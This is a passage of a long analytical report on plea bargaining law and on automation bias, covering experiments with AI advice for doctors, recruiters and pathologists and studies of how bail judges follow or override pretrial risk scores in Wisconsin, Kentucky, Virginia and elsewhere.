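Prosecutors in Missouri charged Galin Frye with driving on a revoked licence and wrote to his lawyer offering two deals, one of them a misdemeanor plea with 90 days in jail. The lawyer never told him, and the offers expired after about six weeks. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and got three years in prison. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that defence lawyers must generally tell their clients about formal offers on favourable terms.

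The court decided *Lafler v. Cooper* the same day. Anthony Cooper knew about his plea offer but rejected it on bad legal advice. After a trial, his minimum sentence was three and a half times as long as the one offered, according to the Library of Defense, a reference site for defence lawyers. The majority held that a fair trial does not cure bad advice of this kind. A defendant in Cooper's position must show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer, that the prosecutor and judge would have let it stand, and that it would have left him better off.

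Both votes were 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that Frye had lost only the chance of a bargain "to which he had no entitlement in the first place", as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules ineffective assistance of counsel extends to pleadings* (2012) reports.

These rulings help people who lost a good offer. Someone who accepted a bad one must meet the ordinary test for ineffective counsel, which Ramesh (2024) describes as showing that the lawyer's work was deficient and that this harmed the defendant. To show harm after a guilty plea, the defendant generally has to prove that he would have insisted on a trial without the lawyer's errors. The jailed man in the example would struggle to prove this even if his lawyer had never opened the file, because a good lawyer would also have advised him to take the plea.

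Neither *Missouri v. Frye* nor *Lafler v. Cooper* sets a minimum time for which a plea offer must stay open. A prosecutor can make an "exploding offer" at the first hearing and withdraw it the same day, when the defence lawyer may have only a police report. *Creating Constitutional Procedure* argues that the rulings could help curb such offers, but *The Shadow Bargainers* points out that the court has so far regulated only the advice defendants get, not the bargaining itself. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) predicted in *Frye and Lafler* that prosecutors would put more offers in writing and that judges would want a record of them. Such a record proves that the client heard the offer, but not that the lawyer had time to assess it.

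Even in an hour, a lawyer may notice that the alleged facts don't fit the charge, warn a client who is not a citizen that a conviction could lead to deportation, or persuade the prosecutor to allow another week. The best use of that hour may be to argue for the client's release. In the example, release makes trial the better choice even without new evidence about the crime, whereas weeks of investigation might not.

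### What the judge can add at the plea hearing

Before accepting a plea, the judge asks whether the defendant understands the charge and the rights he is giving up, whether anyone has threatened him, and whether there is a factual basis for the plea. These questions protect defendants who are confused or whose lawyer has promised them something the agreement does not contain.

A plea hearing gives much less protection to a defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail. He understands the deal, nobody has threatened him, and he prefers it to three more months in jail. If he is innocent, the only false answer he has to give is that he committed the crime, and the judge has heard no witness who might contradict him.

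A judge who suspects that a defendant is pleading guilty to get out of jail could release the defendant first and take the plea a week later. By then the plea offer may have expired, and judges generally cannot make a prosecutor renew it.

The task force's 14 principles, reproduced in NACDL's *Resolution in Support of the 14 Principles*, address most of these problems. Under the principles, lawyers should have a meaningful chance to investigate without risk of penalty to the client. Defendants should get all the available evidence, and enough time to review it, before they must answer an offer. Nobody should use bail or detention to induce a plea. The American Bar Association adopted the principles in August 2023, according to The Plea Bargaining Blog's *ABA Adopts the 14 Principles on Plea Bargaining* (2023), but as a professional association it cannot impose them on courts or prosecutors.

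### The case for plea bargaining

A plea offer gives the defendant a choice he would not otherwise have. The jailed man stands to lose 4.2 months if he goes to trial and three if he pleads guilty, so banning the offer would leave him worse off. For a guilty defendant facing strong evidence, a plea replaces the uncertainty of trial with a known and usually shorter sentence, and the victim does not have to testify. NDAA stresses this certainty and leniency, and the value to everyone of ending a case. According to Rutgers Law School's *Plea Bargain Task Force Report Urges Fairer Justice System*, the task force also accepts that pleas save money and give defendants certainty.

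Courts also have limited time for trials. If 5% of the federal defendants who pleaded guilty in 2025 had insisted on a trial, the courts would have had to hold about 4,800 trials instead of 1,563. The National District Attorneys Association argues that holding many more trials would require spending that no legislature is likely to approve.

The argument from choice depends on the plea offer not changing what the defendant faces at trial. But prosecutors also choose the charges, and the task force found that some threaten more charges, or charges with mandatory minimum sentences, to get a plea. If the prosecutor in the example threatened a charge that carried 18 months instead of six, the man could expect to lose 4.2 months by going to trial even if he were free until then, the same as if he were held in jail on the original charge. NDAA replies that judges alone decide the sentence after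 a trial, but a mandatory minimum takes much of that decision away from them.

Calling pleas lenient also assumes that the defendant would otherwise have got something worse. Some people in Stevenson's study were convicted through a plea when they would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped. The Cato Institute's *Plea Bargaining Stands Accused* (2023), by a member of the task force, argues that because pleas take so few resources, the government can pursue marginal cases it would drop if each one required a jury trial. If so, plea bargaining creates some of the cases that seem to make it necessary.

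Courts are short of trial time, but they can try some cases without a jury instead of relying on pleas. In Philadelphia, where judges try many felony cases this way, pleas produced about 78% of felony convictions, compared with an estimated 90–95% nationally. The shortage also creates some of the pressure to plead guilty by lengthening the wait for trial. If the court could try the jailed man in one month instead of three, his expected time in jail would be 2.6 months with a trial and three with the plea, so he would do better to fight the charge.

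## Automation bias and other reasons for following a machine

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, when other available evidence shows that the machine is wrong. An official who accepts a risk score or an AI summary may not notice there was anything to question, whereas a jailed defendant who takes a plea offer usually knows what he is giving up. If overload makes automation bias more likely, that would support the second premise of the argument from time, that people who are short of time take the ready answer. But people also follow machines for other reasons, some of them sensible, and the agreement rate alone does not show why they did so.

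Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output. Suppose the summary of our Iranian claimant's interview gives the wrong year for his arrest. The caseworker refuses the claim because that year conflicts with a court document, without checking the transcript, which has the right year. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out the brother's arrest and the caseworker never considers it. If nothing in the file contradicts the summary, the mistake is not automation bias.

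### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, attributes both errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks has to choose which to watch, and a machine that is usually right seems to need less watching. Neglecting it does no harm most of the time, but when the machine fails, the person may be too busy with another task to see the evidence against it on the next screen.

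The review found that people monitor a machine poorly when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This was true of both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not correct it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, which is a problem for the Home Office because it relies partly on telling caseworkers to read all the evidence.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation bias also appears when people have a single task, perhaps because some output is hard to check. It could therefore affect a caseworker with only one file open as well as a pilot watching several instruments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. On this evidence, summaries should produce more automation bias than risk scores, which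 are quicker to check.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments are useful here because the researchers know the right answers. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each put 50 mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

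| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A more recent trial used GPT-4o, the model behind the Home Office's asylum tools. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult the model's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for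 the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so the gaps include both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. A physician who scored 73% with wrong advice might have scored the same with none. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than they were unaided.

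Everyday practice may differ from experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that supports referrals to specialists. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The two groups' notes also showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. These doctors evidently did not copy the machine wholesale, but this comparison did not involve planted errors, so it is weak evidence of what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

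### Anchoring on a number

Even the radiologists' large drop in accuracy need not all be automation bias. They may have looked carefully at each image and still let the suggested category pull their own estimate towards it. Anchoring is the tendency for the first figure a person sees to influence later estimates, even if the figure is irrelevant. The usual measure of how far someone moves is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (machine's estimate − first estimate)

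Moving towards a score can be reasonable. If a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing his hearing, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, the judge has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 can be reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant, and that people typically give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3.

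A researcher could separate anchoring from automation bias by showing people the same number but saying that it came from a random draw. An anchored person would still drift towards it, while someone who defers to machines would have no reason to. The researcher could also record which documents people open, because an anchored judge may have read the whole file, while a judge with automation bias has often stopped looking through it.

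### Rational trust in a good tool

Following a reliable tool without checking it can be the best use of limited time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, a person who sensibly accepts all the advice of a tool with a 1% error rate will over-rely on it in about one case in a hundred, and those cases will look the same in the data as automation bias.

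Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out the calculation. In his model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the person deciding, and checking costs C but always reveals the right answer. It is worth checking only if

chance that the machine is wrong > C

Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases of a certain kind, and a check would catch the error. If the time a check takes is worth 3% as much as preventing one wrong decision, the official should check. A heavier caseload makes that time more valuable, because it is taken from other files. If it becomes worth 8% as much, the same official should stop checking and accept that 5% of these decisions will be wrong. The official then rubber-stamps these cases without any automation bias. A wrongly refused claimant would put a much higher value on the check.

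The model also implies that a better machine can lead to worse decisions. People check a useless machine every time, but they may skip the check on one that is good but still makes mistakes. Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick the candidates with strong mathematical ability. He could mark their decisions because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practise on the first 12 applications. The table gives adjusted results for the other 32.

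| | No AI | AI about 75% accurate | AI about 85% accurate | AI over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool. They were no more accurate, even though their tool was better. Dell'Acqua concludes that they did worse, but the evidence is thin. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance, and a second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence, gave a borderline result.

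The same table shows a larger effect in the opposite direction. Recruiters using the 85% accurate tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They overrode the tool in about a quarter of cases, and on these averages only about three in ten overrides were correct, well short of the half needed to improve on the tool. Even with a nearly perfect tool, recruiters overrode it 15% of the time and were nearly always wrong when they did.

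Changing the tool's known accuracy is therefore a good way to test whether people trust it rationally. These recruiters followed the AI less as it got worse, which suggests they used some judgement, though they trusted every tool except the worst one too little.

### Fear of blame

An official who departs from a risk score and turns out to be wrong has to explain the decision without being able to point to the score, as they could have if they had followed it. An official might therefore read the whole file, conclude that the score is wrong and follow it anyway. More training in spotting errors would not help in this case, because the official already knows the score is wrong.

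Asking officials for their private opinion before they make the official decision would distinguish fear of blame from automation bias. An official who fears blame would disagree with the tool privately but follow it in the decision, while one with automation bias would agree with it both times. An agency could also test for fear of blame by varying only whether supervisors see each override.

Experiments on stakes are relevant, but they do not isolate fear. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant difference in reliance between people making higher-stakes and lower-stakes decisions. If anything, those with more at stake took longer and still tended to accept more wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), paying participants for correct answers made them ask for AI advice much less often and made them more willing to suspend judgement,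 while AI advice made them less willing to do so. Blame could have quite different effects from a bonus, because a bonus rewards a right answer whatever its source, while blame may fall only on the official who visibly disagreed with the tool.

### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a tool's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. A researcher can detect it by changing the name or ethnicity of the person in the file while keeping the advice and other evidence the same. If the rate of agreement with the advice changes, automation bias cannot be the whole explanation.

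Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that was supposedly 95% accurate at predicting performance. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to believe.

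In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% of participants given an algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those given a score from consultants. A second study with 904 people also found no significant difference. Most participants in both groups dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The second study also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3% of cases if she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. This is the three studies' main evidence for selective adherence, and it is not strong. The difference is statistically significant only on a test for an effect in the predicted direction. Most of it came from participants who saw the consultants' scores (12.9% against 6.2%). Among those who saw the algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage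 point, though the study was too small to show that the gap differed between the two groups.

The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, gave the opposite result. The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher if she had a Moroccan surname (5.0% against 8.3%), and they followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants (4.8% against 8.6%). The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The respondents may also have wanted to look unprejudiced in a survey run by a government-owned panel.

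Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe earlier American experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, who asked members of the public to predict from arrest details whether defendants would reoffend. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score gave it more weight when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. In a similar experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people hardly changed their predictions in response to the algorithm, even when they received feedback that it was accurate or a reward for being right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that these experiments are a poor test of automation bias because participants had no separate evidence contradicting the score.

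The attention account may explain why the Dutch participants resisted the machine when the radiologists did not. In the school-board task, participants made a single decision and saw the contrary evidence in the same small table as the score, whereas the radiologists had to find it themselves across many images. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest another reason, which is that pilots and clinicians have long experience of reliable machines, while most of the participants in the school-board task had little experience of algorithms.

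### Experiments with a time limit

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes professionals rely more on AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each session, a countdown limited the experts to ten seconds per image for half of the images.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
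|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right judgements changed to match a wrong AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

An assessment counts as right here if it falls on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By this measure, automation bias occurred in about 7% of assessments both with and without time pressure. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, though 19 cases are too few to be sure. Reliance on the AI, measured by a version of the weight of advice, also rose modestly but significantly under time pressure.

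The 7% figure is a share of all cases, but only cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong could count, so the rate among those cases must be higher. On the other hand, nobody repeated the task without the AI. Some experts would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look anyway, and some of those changes would have been counted as automation bias.

The second row of the table may matter more to a manager. Experts with an AI and ten seconds made smaller errors on average than experts with no AI and no time limit. The AI round always came second, so practice may have helped. Even so, someone relying on a decent tool under time pressure can do better than someone working without one at their own pace.

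In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested longer periods by giving 40 experienced software developers either one hour or four to build a web application with whatever AI tools they liked. Software used recordings of each developer's work to estimate how many steps the job would have taken without AI. The score is the share of those steps that the AI saved, so a developer who took six steps instead of ten would score 0.4. The average score was 0.45 for developers given one hour and 0.31 for those given four.

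More familiar measures did not show a clear difference. Developers with one hour kept more of the AI's code, but that result could be chance, and the two groups reported almost the same mental effort. An agency that counted only accepted outputs might not notice that its staff were leaving more of the thinking to the AI. The study is weaker evidence that time pressure causes reliance. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed this from earlier research and used it to validate their score, so they would presumably have doubted the score if it had not risen.

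Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time limits increased dependence on automation and another in which they reduced it. The difference may depend partly on when people see the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compares two experiments with AI advice under time pressure. In one, people saw the recommendation first and tended to stay with it, while in the other they decided first and tended to stay with their own answer.

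### The ready answer

People in a hurry seem to keep the first answer they have. A caseworker who reads the AI summary before the transcript starts with the AI's version, but an experienced judge may have decided what to do about a shoplifting charge before looking at the score. More time pressure could therefore make the caseworker follow the tool more and the judge follow it less. The second premise of the argument from time holds in both cases, but only the caseworker's first answer comes from the AI.

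Laboratory studies provide good evidence that wrong advice misleads professionals, and fairly good evidence that competing tasks make people monitor machines less. There is weaker evidence that time pressure alone makes people accept a machine's advice without scrutiny. With ten seconds per image, the pathologists still gave slightly more weight to their own earlier estimates than to the AI's.

People may also accept the answer they are given when they have plenty of time. Dell'Acqua paid his recruiters for an hour, which allowed about 80 seconds per application, but those with no AI or one of the two better tools spent only about 20 seconds on each. *Raising the Stakes* found that people who took longer over a decision rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its right advice, so taking longer was not clearly linked to better judgement.

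Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a caseload, because in practice the pressure comes from the number of cases. Neither they nor Padmakumar and colleagues varied that number. Their participants had no queue of claimants and no monthly target, and used the tools for hours at most. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that perform well. A caseworker who has checked 500 summaries and found nothing wrong has more reason to skip the next transcript than someone using the tool for the first time.

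## Judges and pretrial risk scores

Unlike most participants in laboratory studies of automation bias, bail judges have a queue of real defendants, often only a few minutes for each, and sometimes years of experience with the same tool. Researchers have measured how closely American judges follow risk scores and, in separate studies, whether judges are right when they depart from them. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters showed that a low rate of agreement with an algorithm does not prove good judgement.

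### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered criminal cases in the order they arrived. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the judge a printout of the defendant's Public Safety Assessment only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) could therefore compare the two groups of cases as a drug trial would.

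The printout showed the scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest as well. Sometimes the defence lawyer described the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, and the prosecutor added details about the arrest or the defendant's record.

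The table covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, each followed for 12 months. A threshold of $1,000 separates smaller from larger bail.

| | Judge had no score | Judge had the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released on a promise | 705 | 705 |
| Smaller cash bail | 132 | 130 |
| Larger cash bail | 106 | 113 |
| Missed a court date | 276 | 282 |
| Arrested for a new offence | 264 | 259 |

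The judge released the same number of people on a promise to return to court in each group, and the defendants' later behaviour was almost the same. Imai and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

The score did affect some individual cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in roughly 70% of cases, and showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without it. The total number of releases hardly changed, so the score must have made the judge stricter in about as many cases as it made the judge more lenient.

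### Counting mistakes that nobody can observe

A judge at a first hearing can release someone who is then arrested again, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records show only the first kind of error, because nobody knows what defendants required to post bail would have done if released without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random split to get round this problem. The share of defendants who would have stayed out of trouble should be about the same in both groups. The judge either releases such a defendant, which is correct, or demands bail, which is a mistake. If correct releases go up by one percentage point when the judge sees the score, unnecessary bail must have gone down by one point, even though nobody can identify the defendants concerned. So

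change in mistakes = change in releases that went wrong − change in releases that went right

In the earlier version of the data, 22.4% of defendants without a score were released on a promise and then arrested again, compared with 21.3% of those with one. The share released on a promise and not arrested again was 52.4% without a score and 53.1% with one. Together, these figures suggest that the score reduced mistakes by a little under two percentage points. But by a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about seven points in either direction in a trial of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of the method and found no significant change in mistakes, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. The score could still have a small benefit or do a small amount of harm.

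The tool never decided a case, but staff could work out its recommendation for every defendant, including those whose scores the judge never saw. When the judge and the tool agree, they are right or wrong together, so only disagreements matter to the comparison. If the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended bail, the defendant's later conduct shows which of them was right. If the judge demanded bail and the tool recommended release, it is unknown which was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range, with one end assuming that all of those defendants would have been arrested again if released and the other assuming that none would. The range is narrow enough to be useful because the tool was usually harsher than the judge.

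In the study, using the tool alone would have led to unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly preventing more new arrests. Whether the tool was less accurate overall depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted. The judge was clearly more accurate if unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio the result is uncertain, and the tool was not clearly more accurate at any ratio tested. Llama 3, an open language model long since overtaken by newer ones, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

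These results come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method pending the full analysis. They also searched for the best rule for when to show the judge a score. The rule they found would show one only for defendants with high scores on every measure, and would reduce mistakes by about one percentage point.

### Lenient recommendations in Kentucky

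Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the scores ran from 0 to 24, where 0 to 5 meant low risk and 14 to 24 meant high risk. A court officer phoned a judge within a day of an arrested person's arrival at the jail and described the case, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

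Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the highest score that brought a recommendation for leniency, with those who scored 14. Even before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to release the first group without money bail, partly because the officer described them as moderate risk instead of high. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The estimated effect of the recommendation is the difference, 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so the effect is about 40% of that rate. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. Allowing for this could reduce the effect to 4.6 points, or about 30% of the rate.

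The recommendation gave most judges little new information, because by Albright's estimate they had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. The most persuasive evidence comes from people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. The same fear of blame might lead an official to follow a score against their own view, but here it favoured the defendant. Another possible explanation is that some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

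Judges still overrode the recommendation very often. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose from 31% to 46%, so more than half still did not get it. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Presumably the release rate rose less than the use of lenient bail because many of the people who benefited from lenient bail would otherwise have paid to get out.

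Compliance also varied from place to place. In a 2024 draft of the paper, Albright found that judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. As a result, the law widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

### Fading influence in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help judges find low-risk offenders whom they could spare from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the score's influence on sentences declined over time. This decline seems to contradict Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's expectation that deference would grow as officials got used to a reliable system.

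Judges' departures from the Virginia tool were related to the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race, and when judges departed from it for Black defendants, they tended towards longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool strictly would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. That estimate assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have behaved like released people with the same score. The departures were not necessarily mistakes, because sentences are meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent reoffending.

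### When judges overrule the algorithm

Bail is a better test of judges' predictions, because judges are often legally required to consider little besides the risk of a missed hearing or a new crime. In a study of New York City that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated the results if it had made the decisions. The model could have reduced missed hearings and new crimes by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in either.

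The judges had the most trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when they faced a serious one. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general habits without their one-off reactions.

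Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who already had a risk-score tool, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The tool recommended detaining the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for new crimes and releasing everyone else. Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

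In every 100 cases, the judges refused to release about ten people whom the tool would have released, and released about nine whom it would have detained, so their overrides hardly changed the number of people in jail. Defendants released against the tool's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss a hearing or face a new arrest than those released in line with it.

To measure the effect of these exchanges, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they asked how the 83% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Otherwise a judge could look worse than the algorithm just by releasing more people.

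Some of the defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The city assigned judges more or less at random within each shift, and some of them released almost everyone below a given score. The later behaviour of those judges' defendants shows roughly what would have happened if everyone below that score had gone free. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of missed hearings and new arrests, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

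The judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, so about two more people per 100 defendants missed a hearing or were arrested again. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The true figure for the second group could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% estimate is firmer, and Angelova and colleagues report the same figure in the version published by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

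Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new arrests, counted only violent ones, or weighted each outcome by its cost to society, which suggests that the results do not arise from judges caring about something other than average risk. Judges who were more accurate also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so a trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment does not explain the results either.

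### What the better judges used

The remaining 10% of judges, only about six people, did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The estimates are too noisy to identify each of them with confidence. Their success was probably more than luck, because when Angelova and colleagues split the cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge's performance in the first half predicted performance in the second.

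The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. An agreement rate therefore could not have distinguished the two groups, just as it could not distinguish reviewers B and C in the earlier example. The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool did not count. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak sign of risk, and too little to warnings that court staff had added to the report, such as a threat to a victim.

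In a survey, the weaker judges said demographic factors such as race mattered far more to their decisions on money bail than the better judges did. The better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug or alcohol problems and what the defendant could afford. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of setting money bail. These answers may partly reflect how judges like to see themselves, but they fit the court records.

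Weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, even though one person's arrest provides almost no information about the next defendant. Detention makes guilty pleas more likely, so those defendants may be convicted as well as jailed.

Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group was so small that this result could easily change in another city.

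### Ranking defendants and drawing the line

In Dane County the tool alone was harsher than the judge, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the tool. These findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's ranking of defendants together with the local rule that turns scores into recommendations. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to each judge's, so they tested only the ranking.

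In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants, 25 would be arrested again if released. A tool ranks the defendants perfectly by risk, but the county has set it to recommend cash bail for the 40 riskiest. It therefore recommends bail for all 25 and, unnecessarily, for 15 others. A judge who ranks defendants less accurately sets bail for 25 people, 15 of whom would be arrested again if released. The judge sets unnecessary bail for only ten people and so looks less harsh than the tool, but releases ten people who are arrested again. If the county lowered the number from 40 to 25, the tool would make no mistakes.

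Dane County's recommendations may therefore have been too harsh because of a local policy choice, even if the scores ranked people well. The judge there also had more information than the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, including the police officer's account and what the two lawyers said. The mid-Atlantic judges generally decided before the hearing, using a report that court staff had prepared. The Dane County judge may have added useful facts, or may simply have been more lenient than the county's rule, and the two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

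Ashesh Rambachan's later work on the New York data, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, suggests a middle course. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Having an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occurred improved outcomes, but whether it was better to replace every decision depended on how one weighed the harm of jail against the harm of crime.

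### Judges' own formulas

A judge who ignores a score may still be following a rule of thumb. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues looked for such rules in about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate's decisions. Each tree was a series of up to five yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, pending cases and earlier revocations of release. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the trees correctly predicted at least 85% of decisions, excluding cases that no good tree could explain.

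Someone who always guessed "refused" would be right almost as often, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases. Comparing similar cases is more informative, and shows that a defendant's chances depended heavily on which magistrate was sitting. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

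Manchanda and colleagues also read the records of a sample of the unexplained cases. Every case in the sample involved a recording error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. At least in the last group, the magistrates were apparently responding to the facts of the case.

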